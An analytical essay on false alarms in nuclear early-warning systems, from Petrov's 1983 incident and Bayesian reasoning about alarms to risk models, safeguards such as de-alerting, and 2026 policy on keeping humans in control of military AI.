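On 26 September 1983 the computer at Serpukhov-15 gave its alert the "highest" reliability rating. The rating presumably measured how closely the signal matched the program's description of a launch. Petrov needed to know the chance that missiles were really on their way, which also depends on how often attacks happen and how often the system raises a false alarm. An officer who mistakes the reliability rating for that chance will find almost any serious alarm convincing, which is one way reliance on readouts could have made war more likely.

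### From an alarm to the chance of an attack

A warning system can detect most real attacks even if nearly all its alarms are false. Suppose, in an invented example, that a real attack comes on 1 night in 100,000, that the system detects 90 per cent of real attacks, and that it raises a grave false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Over a million nights there would be 10 attacks, of which the system would detect 9, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real would therefore be 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9 per cent.

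Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answer. The odds of an attack after an alarm equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the alarm is to sound during an attack than on an ordinary night. Here the multiplier is 0.9 divided by 0.001, or 900. The alarm is strong evidence, but it raises the odds of an attack only from 1:100,000 to about 1:111.

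If frightened leaders put the chance of an attack on any given night at 1 in 1,000, then by that estimate the same alarm has about a 47 per cent chance of being real, even though the satellites and the program have not changed.

The number of missiles shown also changes the odds that an attack is real. If a false alarm is 50 times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles, an officer who sees five should divide those odds by 50.

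| Chance of an attack that night, before the alarm | What the officer takes into account | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | The alarm alone | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | The alarm alone | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | The alarm and the count of five missiles | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000 | The alarm and the count of five missiles | 1.8% |

Petrov put the odds at 50-50. With these numbers, he would have had to believe before the siren sounded that the chance of an attack that night was about 1 in 19. He may have been far more afraid of war than the low figure invented here suggests, or he may have thought that Oko hardly ever raised such an alarm. He may also have trusted the computer too much, even while rejecting its warning.

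American procedure apparently counted the expectation of an attack as evidence of one. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, its general estimate of how likely an attack was. Positive signs from any two of them justified a report of high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor would be enough to justify such a report.

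NORAD was right to let tension affect its judgement, since the starting odds matter so much, but tension deserves less weight than a second sensor. Suppose a radar would confirm 90 per cent of real attacks and only one in a thousand false satellite alarms. In the calm case, its confirmation would raise the chance of a real attack from 0.9 per cent to about 89 per cent, whereas a hundredfold increase in the starting odds would raise it only to 47 per cent. Blair added that in a crisis NORAD would treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Under that rule, a broken sensor during a political crisis could have made NORAD highly confident of an attack that no instrument had detected.

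### Twenty-eight checks and one reflection

Petrov was suspicious because the alarm had passed all of the computer's 28 or 29 checks. Suppose there were 28, and a false target would pass each one half the time. If the checks were independent, a false target would pass them all about once in 268 million tries, and a perfect score would be close to proof of a launch. But if a single reflection could satisfy every check at once, a false target would pass them all half the time, and the other 27 checks would add nothing to the first.

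Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can matter even when it is rare. Suppose only one false target in a thousand passes or fails every check together. One false target in 2,000 would then get a perfect score for that reason, compared with one in 268 million by luck, so practically every false alarm with a perfect score would come from a shared fault. A long list of checks on the same data is good at removing random noise but does little else. Petrov's doubt was therefore more reasonable than it sounds, although a real missile would presumably have passed the checks too.

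Separate sensors protect against false warnings better than multiple displays do. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a set of slides on nuclear command and control, summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became the American defence secretary. Carter thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false reports at the same time, but warned that if they shared a way of failing, the system might defeat itself. Multiple displays give no protection if they share a source. In November 1979, screens at four American command posts showed the same false Soviet attack because they all took it from NORAD's computers.

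People can also fail from a common cause. If three command posts in a row each examined their own evidence and caught nine in ten false alarms, only one false alarm in a thousand would get past all three. But if the second and third posts simply accepted whatever the first endorsed, one in ten would get through, a hundred times as many. Automation bias can have the same effect if all three posts look at the same readout and trust it for the same reason. So it matters a great deal whether the officers above Petrov had radar data, or only a copy of his alarm and his opinion of it.

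### Choosing when the alarm should sound

A sensor measures infrared light, and somebody has to decide how bright and how steady that light must be to trigger a missile warning. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, describe the two errors that imperfect sensors cause, missed signals and false alerts. With the same equipment, engineers can reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

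Suppose the Soviet command had lowered the warning threshold so that the system caught 99 per cent of attacks instead of 90, but gave ten times as many false alarms. If an attack came on 1 night in 100,000, the change would catch about one more attack every 3,000 years. Grave false alarms would go from one every three years or so to three or four a year, and the chance that any one alarm was real would fall from 0.9 per cent to 0.1. An organisation whose leader has told it above all "not to miss" an attack will be tempted to make that change, because everybody can picture a missed attack, while the danger from the extra alarms is spread over many nights on which probably nothing happens.

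How much an officer should rely on an alarm also depends on the action it would prompt. Acting makes sense when the chance of an attack multiplied by the harm of doing nothing is greater than the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the harm of acting needlessly. If losing the bombers would be 10,000 times as bad as starting their engines for nothing, a commander should start them whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 10,000. A warning that is 0.9 per cent likely to be true easily justifies starting the engines, but it comes nowhere near justifying a missile launch, because a needless launch would itself start a nuclear war.

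One threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes. A sensitive alarm is sensible if it only wakes crews and starts telephone calls, but dangerous if people further up the chain of command treat it as a finding that an attack is under way. Waiting for stronger evidence is also risky. Blum and Paté-Cornell point out in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) that the right moment to warn depends on how much lead time the response plans assume. A force that needs 15 minutes to launch its missiles has to accept weaker evidence than one that can wait an hour, so the war plan partly determines how many false alarms reach the leadership.

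### Models of accidental nuclear war

Since the 1980s several researchers have tried to use real numbers in such calculations. Much of the American data came through *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Marsh, a lieutenant, took up the subject after six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, the political scientist Michael Wallace and his colleagues Crissey and Sennott (1986) built the best-known early model of whether crews could resolve a false alarm before leaders ran out of time to decide. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless their country adopted launch on warning, and they thought both superpowers expected to adopt it in a serious crisis. On that assumption, NORAD's records implied that a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe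 enough to trigger an attack about 50 per cent of the time.

The calculation compares the average time crews need to resolve an alarm, y minutes, with the time leaders have before they must decide, w minutes. If resolution times follow the usual exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still open at the deadline is e^(−w/y). Barrett and his co-authors later used an average of about three and a half minutes, and NORAD's median yearly alarm count for 1977 to 1983 was 149, or about 12 in a 30-day crisis. With 16 minutes to decide, each alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of outlasting the deadline, and the chance that at least one of the 12 does so is about 12 per cent. With 11 minutes, the chance of at least one rises to about 41 per cent. For missiles fired from submarines close to the coast, leaders may have practically no time to decide, and then every alarm outlasts the deadline.

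The 50 per cent is the chance of a sufficiently bad alarm, which would lead to war only if somebody believed it and fired. In an interview that Banner (1986) published as *Untrustworthy PALS*, Wallace said that a person in the loop would merely be "watching screens go berserk". With only a minute to act, he said, people follow standard procedures, so it doesn't matter whether a human or software makes the decision. His model thus comes close to assuming total automation bias.

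The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 count against that assumption, because officers disbelieved the screens within a minute or so. They also suggest that an alarm may stay open long after people stop believing it. The conference of 3 June 1980 lasted about 18 minutes, although NORAD called the warning false within the first minute. A model that uses the length of the conference to measure how long an alarm took to resolve would count most of that time as dangerous uncertainty. However, none of these alarms came during a crisis like the one Wallace had in mind.

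### A fault tree for false alarms

The 2013 study by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimates the yearly chance of war. It uses a fault tree, a diagram that shows which events must combine to cause an accident. For an ordinary false alarm to start a war, it must be serious enough to prompt a Threat Assessment Conference, officers must promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and leaders must decide to launch. Barrett and colleagues multiply the yearly number of alarms by the probability of each later step, then add the results for different kinds of alarm, including a nuclear terrorist attack that one side mistakes for the other's missiles.

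In NORAD's data, each year had either no serious alarms or two. The study assumed that the yearly chance of a crisis was between zero and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, and that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. It treated the Soviet and later Russian warning system as equivalent to the American one. Because there was too little evidence to fix most of these figures, the study ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from the whole range of each.

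The average estimate was a 2 per cent chance per year that one side would launch in response to a false warning, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis lowered the average to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

The most important input for automation bias is the probability that leaders would fire when their officers tell them an attack is under way. It is also the weakest input, because nobody knows that probability. For a crisis, Barrett and his co-authors allowed any value from zero to one, which averages a half. For calmer times they had a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. If every probability is assumed to be equally likely at the start, one case without a launch gives an average of one third. The estimate therefore includes a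 one-in-three chance that leaders would start a nuclear war over a convincing false alarm in peacetime, based on one incident whose seriousness Podvig doubts. If he is right and the incident should not count, the same formula gives a half, and the estimated risk goes up.

The paper acknowledges that it leaves out most of what researchers know about how people make nuclear decisions, and it advises readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values. It also assumes that both countries might fire before any warhead had exploded. If Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions, much of the Soviet share of the estimate disappears.

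### One officer's weight in the estimate

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used a simpler method and covered the whole Cold War. He listed mishaps on both sides and judged a false missile warning to be five times as likely to deceive people as an accident during a crisis, and ten times as likely as an accident in calmer times. He also used his own judgement to set the chance that each mistake would have led to war if nobody had corrected it, such as 76 per cent for the November 1979 alarm and 30 per cent for Petrov's. He calculated a 34.9 per cent chance that some mishap would have caused a nuclear war between 1945 and 1989, or about 1 per cent a year.

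Lundgren counts only one case in which people mistook a mishap for an enemy attack, on 26 September 1983, even though Petrov reported that night's alarm as false. Lundgren reasons that the Soviet command had set up error-prone equipment and procedures that should have produced a report of an attack, and that Petrov departed from them. He therefore treats the night as a failure of the system and the correct report as an accident.

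When he leaves the incident out, the estimate drops from 34.9 to 14.6 per cent. Counting it as an alarm that the system handled properly would give almost the same chance of a mistake per mishap as leaving it out. More than half of the estimated risk depends on whether the readout rule was as strict as Petrov said. If Petrov's commander, Nikolai Sobinov, was right that Petrov followed his instructions, the lower figure is better. This gap is the closest the published models come to measuring how much risk reliance on the readout added, and it depends on the disputed memories of a few retired officers.

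Even the lower figure is very uncertain. Lundgren gives a 95 per cent interval of 3.5 to 78.3 per cent around his main estimate. When he added the risk of deliberate escalation in a crisis and then halved or doubled seven of his assumptions together, the total ranged from 7.3 to 91.2 per cent.

Later work has not much narrowed the uncertainty. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year, within a range of 0.3 to 3, mainly because 10 per cent seems too high and 0.1 per cent too low. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe 14 ways a war could begin and call their data a first step towards estimating the probability. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023)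 concluded that little direct evidence exists for any empirical estimate. Several estimates are near 1 per cent a year, but their agreement is only mildly reassuring because they rely on much of the same history and some of the same guesses.

### What a measure of trust would need

None of the three models of false alarms has a separate figure for how much warning crews trusted their computers. Wallace gives the crews' judgement almost no role, Barrett and his co-authors include it in the probability that officers promote an alarm, and Lundgren infers it from the events of one night.

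As a rough illustration, suppose a duty officer using his own judgement confirms one false alarm in ten, while an officer under a strict rule to follow the readout confirms them all. If a false alarm can go no further without his confirmation, the rule makes an accidental war ten times as likely, but if the alarm goes up automatically and his superiors ignore his opinion, the rule makes no difference. Serpukhov-15 probably fell between these cases, because the alarm went up automatically and Petrov's assessment followed. The risk added by the rule therefore depended less on Petrov's own trust in the computer than on how much his superiors relied on his report.

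A very small risk may still be very small after a tenfold increase, and the evidence that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions suggests that the risk from this route was small to begin with.

### Normal accidents and checks that held

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because their parts affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee and trouble spreads too quickly for anyone to step in. Scott Sagan applied this idea to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. The 1979 and 1980 alarms fit Perrow's argument well. Test software reached the live displays by a route that investigators never found, and the program that engineers installed to catch the faulty chip's next error failed when that error occurred.

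On this view, extra safeguards can cause accidents. Podvig gives the example of a sensor placed beside a missile silo to reassure the other side that nothing has been launched. In a crisis, a report of no launch may only make people suspect that somebody has tampered with the sensor.

The opposing view is that safety came from several imperfect checks in a row, and that no false alarm ever got through all of them. Hart and Goldwater said much the same about June 1980. According to *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Podvig, 2005), the Russian military said it about the Norwegian rocket of 1995, arguing that the alarm went up the chain of command and the system stopped it at the right time. Most of the rest of the world took the same event as proof of how dangerous the system was. Podvig also notes that the checks were of different kinds. In November 1979, satellite data helped to expose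 the error, while in similar Soviet cases, mainly operators did so by doubting their sensors. This variety supports the optimistic view, because different checks are less likely to fail together.

Perrow and Sagan see a false alarm that somebody caught as a sign that the system produces dangerous surprises, while their critics see it as a sign that the checks work. How often false alarms get past the checks would distinguish the two views, but none has done so yet, and the record covers a fairly short period.

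The absence of a nuclear war during the Cold War counts against very high yearly risks, but it is weak evidence for choosing between lower ones. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year throughout the 44 years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been about 64 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, a tenth of that risk, the chance would have been about 96 per cent, which is only one and a half times as high. At 10 per cent a year, it would have been about 1 per cent. Barrett and his co-authors make a similar calculation for the 37 years after 1975 and find that the absence of an accidental war rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only yearly risks above about 8 per cent.

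Counting alarms instead of years does not help much either. NORAD's figures include six serious false alarms between 1977 and 1983, and officers did not escalate any of them to a Missile Attack Conference. Six cases are too few to rule out a system that would escalate more than one such alarm in three. The last check is a president whose own commanders have told him that missiles are coming. There is no American record of that situation, so the claim that the checks worked every time can only be about the lower ones.

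Better evidence would be how often crews accepted a simulated attack as real when they did not know they were in an exercise, and how far each false alarm outside exercises got before somebody stopped it. According to Barrett and his co-authors, NORAD has not released its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

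## Safeguards against acting on a wrong readout

A safeguard can make people less likely to believe a wrong readout, or it can keep them from doing anything irreversible if they do believe it. Militaries have mostly preferred the first approach, because the second also limits how they can respond to a real attack.

### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

Under a two-sensor rule, commanders do not treat an attack as real until satellites and radars have both detected it. This rule is the best protection against an error like that of 26 September 1983.

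An empty radar screen is evidence against an attack only once the missiles should have come into view. In the invented example used earlier, an alarm during a crisis had a 47 per cent chance of being real. If a radar that detects 90 per cent of real attacks finds nothing when the missiles should be above its horizon, that chance falls to about 8 per cent. Until then it stays at 47 per cent, so commanders have to wait to learn anything from an empty screen.

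The Soviet Union had less time to wait than the United States, because its radars stood close to the likely targets and detected missiles late. Podvig calculated in 2006 that missiles from American submarines could reach their targets in Russia in 15 minutes or less, while those from Russian submarines, which kept away from the American coast, needed about 25 minutes.

Gaps in coverage made it even harder to apply a strict rule that both satellites and radar must confirm an attack. The Soviet Union never finished its radar network, and after 1991 most of the radars were in other countries, so Russia lost some of them. Its satellites could not detect missiles fired from the Pacific. An officer who followed the rule would have dismissed a real attack from that direction, even if radar was tracking many warheads.

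Podvig thinks Soviet planners dealt with the shortage of time by assuming that an attack would come only during a crisis. They would then have days to disperse submarines and mobile launchers and move the leaders into bunkers, and they would not need to act on a warning in peacetime. This approach protects well against a peacetime false alarm, but much less well against one during a crisis, when the forces are ready and people half expect an alarm.

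The two-sensor rule also cannot correct an error introduced after the sensors send their data. The false attack warning of November 1979 came from test software, and the rule helped only because officers could check the sensors directly instead of relying on the display. The rule also does not help when a rocket is real but harmless, like the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, because a satellite and a radar could both report the launch correctly.

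### Russia's satellites in 2025 and 2026

Russia has replaced Oko with a new series of warning satellites, launching six between 2015 and 2022. How many still work is uncertain. Three appeared to be operating in March 2025, but by December their orbits suggested that only one was. A missed orbit correction was a good sign that an Oko satellite had failed, because it had to hold its orbit precisely to see missiles against black space. But the new satellites can apparently look straight down at the Earth and need less precision. Satellite trackers also saw that the four newest had been drifting west together since September, which looked like a planned move, and that their radio signals seemed normal.

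*Early warning*, a status page on Podvig's website, lists four satellites that may have been operational in January 2026. Four could probably watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. In October 2026 the Russian defence ministry said it was operating a system of "orbital and radar monitoring of missile-threat directions", according to Sputnik's *Russian Aerospace Forces Create Global Space Control System* (2026). The ministry issued the statement for the annual Space Forces Day and gave no numbers, so it provides little evidence of how many satellites were working.

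Russia's radars are in better shape than in the 1990s. The status page lists working radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit the site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and appear to have damaged both of its radars. The page lists them as operational, but whether they are is not publicly known. If the satellites are as weak as the more pessimistic assessment suggests, Russia has only one kind of sensor covering much of the world, and a two-sensor rule would leave it unable to confirm a warning there.

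### Letting an officer report doubt

The checklist that American officers followed in June 1980 apparently had no step for an officer who distrusted his screen but could not say why it was wrong. Such a step could have him report that his display showed an attack, that the sensors did not, and that he did not know the cause. It would have to be available even to an officer who, like Petrov, had found no fault in the equipment. After such a report, the conference would stay at its lowest level and aircraft would stay on the ground until a sensor detected something. Strategic Air Command adopted part of this procedure after 1980, when it stopped alerting crews on NORAD's readout alone.

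Letting officers mark an alarm "doubtful" when they report it would keep it from escalating after people stop believing it. The mark wouldn't help when an officer believes a wrong readout, and some officers might use it to avoid committing themselves. If they marked every ambiguous alarm "doubtful", their superiors would soon ignore the mark. Commanders would also have to promise not to punish people for using it, which is hard in an organisation that relieves crews of duty for being slow.

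A stronger safeguard requires a person to state how confident he is in an alarm before it goes to senior officers. They then hear a judgement before they see the alarm, but have a minute or two less to respond. NORAD's commander stated his confidence at every conference. At Serpukhov-15, however, the readout went to senior officers before Petrov's opinion did.

The assessment is useful only if everyone knows what it measures. According to Bruce Blair, NORAD's confidence rose when intelligence already suggested that an attack was likely. Leaders who did not realise this might count the crisis twice, once in NORAD's report and again in their own judgement. In the invented example, counting the crisis once gave a 47 per cent chance that an alarm was real, while counting it twice would give about 99 per cent. An officer could prevent this by reporting separately which sensors had detected missiles,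 which should have detected them by then but had not, and what he concluded.

In experiments, people often follow a machine's output even after looking at evidence against it. An officer's assessment is probably more independent if he writes down what the raw data show before he learns the computer's result, though a siren makes that difficult.

### Lower alert levels

Another safeguard, known as de-alerting, prevents people from acting quickly on a false alarm, since they will sometimes believe one. If technicians have removed the warheads from missiles, or submarines are out of range of their targets, nobody can launch an attack within minutes. Half an hour later, no warheads have landed and the mistake is obvious. This is the only safeguard here that would work even if everyone from the duty officer to the president trusted the computer completely.

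Removing targeting data from missiles, as the United States and Russia agreed to do in 1994, is a weaker safeguard, and so is a decision not to launch on warning. Podvig points out that leaders could reverse either step in real time if a warning looked serious enough, as a convincing false alarm would.

Partial de-alerting has a different weakness. Several proposals in the 2000s would have left each side about 500 warheads on high alert and put the rest in reserve. Some of their supporters thought that neither side could then destroy the other's forces in a first strike, so neither would need to launch on warning. Podvig calculated that, if both militaries chose the kinds of missile they had preferred in the past, fewer Russian missiles would survive an American attack than in the force Russia had in 2005. More would survive if Russia put more of its warheads on submarines or only one on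 each silo-based missile, but the Russian military had already rejected those changes.

Most proposals also required each side to show the other that its missiles were off alert. This could be dangerous in a crisis, because if one side began putting warheads back, the other would see this and rush to do the same, and whichever finished first would have a brief advantage. Podvig proposed de-alerting in secret instead. Inspection does nothing to prevent an accident, since a missile without a warhead cannot start a war whether or not anyone has checked it. A government could keep its whole force off alert most of the time and return it to alert at irregular intervals, so an attacker would never know when it was safe to strike. In his 2005 article, Podvig suggested that the two countries begin with public, non-binding promises to de-alert part of their forces.

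This removes the race to re-alert, but it would not reassure Russian planners, who would still have to assume that every American missile was ready and would keep their own reasons for wanting to launch on warning. The public and probably most legislators would also be unable to see the arrangement, so a later commander could drop it without their noticing. Militaries also value having the option to launch on warning. According to an American policy document quoted by Podvig, the United States did not rely on launch on warning, but being able to do it complicated Russian planning and strengthened deterrence.

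### Whether better warning makes war less likely

Better sensors would seem to make Russia safer, and after the Soviet collapse several Western analysts proposed helping it launch satellites, finish radars or install extra sensors. In 1998 the Russian and U.S. governments agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow to share what their warning systems detected, but they had still not set it up when Podvig wrote in 2006.

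Supporters of warning systems argued that commanders with incomplete information might mistake a harmless event for an attack, or fire first in a crisis for fear of being caught unprepared. They said a working system could show commanders that no missiles were coming. If a missile had been launched, the system could also show who launched it, so that commanders did not retaliate against the wrong country.

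Podvig thinks that helping Russia repair its warning system would more probably raise the risk, partly because of trust. As the system decayed, its operators and leaders lost faith in it, which he considers healthy because it made them less likely to act on its warnings. A sudden repair would restore their confidence before they had time to learn the equipment's faults, whether or not it was reliable. The decay itself was less dangerous than it looked. Losing warning is dangerous if it happens suddenly or if commanders discover it during an attack, but the Russian military had watched it happen over years and could adjust.

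He also objects that the exchange adds complexity, because new sensors and data links interact with old ones in ways that designers cannot fully predict. Suppose Russian radars indicate an attack that does not appear in the shared American data. The exchange is meant for this situation, and on an ordinary day a telephone call would resolve the discrepancy. In a crisis, however, Russian officers might conclude that the Americans were hiding their own launch.

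He also doubts that better warning calms a crisis. Leaders don't need it if their procedures never depended on it, and they may be readier to start a crisis if they believe good sensors make it manageable. This last point applies only to crises that governments choose. The tension of September 1983 owed a good deal to the shooting down of an airliner, which nobody had planned as a test of strength.

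The complexity argument seems the stronger of the two. Distrust protects a country only if operators are better at rejecting false alarms than engineers are at preventing them, and it also makes operators more likely to dismiss a real attack. But Podvig is persuasive about sudden change. Russia has since replaced its satellites without outside help, and crews who had learned how Oko behaved when sunlight interfered may know much less about how satellites that look straight down fail. Podvig would prefer to help Russia change its procedures so that no decision depended on early warning, which would make both correct and false readouts matter less.

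### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call China's public agreement a valuable first step but say much work remains.

Congress adopted a similar principle in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which declares it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy rather than a ban with penalties. It covers the step between the president's decision and the launch, but barely addresses the warning that leads to the decision.

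Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Such a line is much simpler than a live exchange of sensor data. An officer with a strange readout could use it to ask the other side about it, though he would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.

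Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with "SI" (super intelligence, the administration's term for AI). Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first promise would cover an analyst's report or an order to board a ship, but the second might not cover either.

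China's written account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning weapons or military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

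A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches usefully rules out a machine that launches by itself, like the automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet officials considered and apparently never deployed. But people were in charge during every false alarm of the Cold War, and would still have been if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Podvig's objection to relying on a person in the decision therefore applies to these promises too, because a person who accepts whatever the screen shows adds little to the computer's warning. The objection is a reason to require more of human control rather than abandon it.

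### Giving human control some content

Several proposals in 2026 went further. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states need to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Cold War cases suggest possible safeguards such as access to sensor data that have not passed through the same software, a right to report doubt without naming a fault, and a minimum time for the decision. Governments could adopt all of these at home, but checking them abroad would be very hard because an outsider cannot see whether an officer thought about the evidence before pressing the key.

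The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, starts from the same difficulty. It raises the question of what human control means if leaders rely on AI-written assessments, or need AI to keep up with events that AI has sped up. Banning AI from the launch decision would not help much, because militaries already use it for intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, and the results can shape how leaders interpret a warning.

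The group, which works to reduce nuclear risks, wants every nuclear-armed country to hold regular fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts look for ways that nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but the group doubts that either assumption holds for AI. A review could find a test message that looks like an attack, or a bad rule, such as one that puts the readout above the crew's own observations. It would be less likely to find a route like the one by which test software reached NORAD's displays in 1979. Developers may also replace an AI model several times between reviews.

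There may still be time to set such rules. Scharre and Depp report that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some work continues on protecting nuclear communications from hackers. Their report seems less urgent than the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account, but the two are compatible because AI can affect a nuclear decision through an ordinary intelligence report long before anyone installs it in a warning centre.

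### Using AI to catch false alarms

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways AI might also make warnings more accurate. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to identify missiles. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise readings from a broken sensor. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources to find connections that analysts might miss.

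Some of this would have been useful in 1983. Gavrilin proposed to the inquiry that engineers adjust the programs using records of many crossings between day and night, which is roughly what machine learning does with far more examples. But a machine learning system can learn only from past events, and by Petrov's account the September alarm was the first of its kind. A detector of faulty sensors would have missed that alarm because the sensor was working. It would also have missed the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 unless it also monitored the computers and messages between the sensors and the screens, as NORAD's simple comparison program later did.

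Agahi is also wary of relying on such systems. They may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political understanding needed to judge whether it is a threat. She cites an American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Keating writes that outdated data were the likely cause and that the role of Maven, the military's AI command system, is still in question. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed it to recheck its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. That should catch some errors, but if the second review uses the same old records as the first, it will repeat the errors in them, much as one reflection passed all of Oko's checks.

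American officers recognized the attack warning of November 1979 as false because their displays did not match the sensor data. Software that merges every source into a single estimate may be more accurate on average, but it can hide such a mismatch. An officer who sees only "95 per cent" cannot tell whether the radars confirmed the launch or had not yet had time to detect it.
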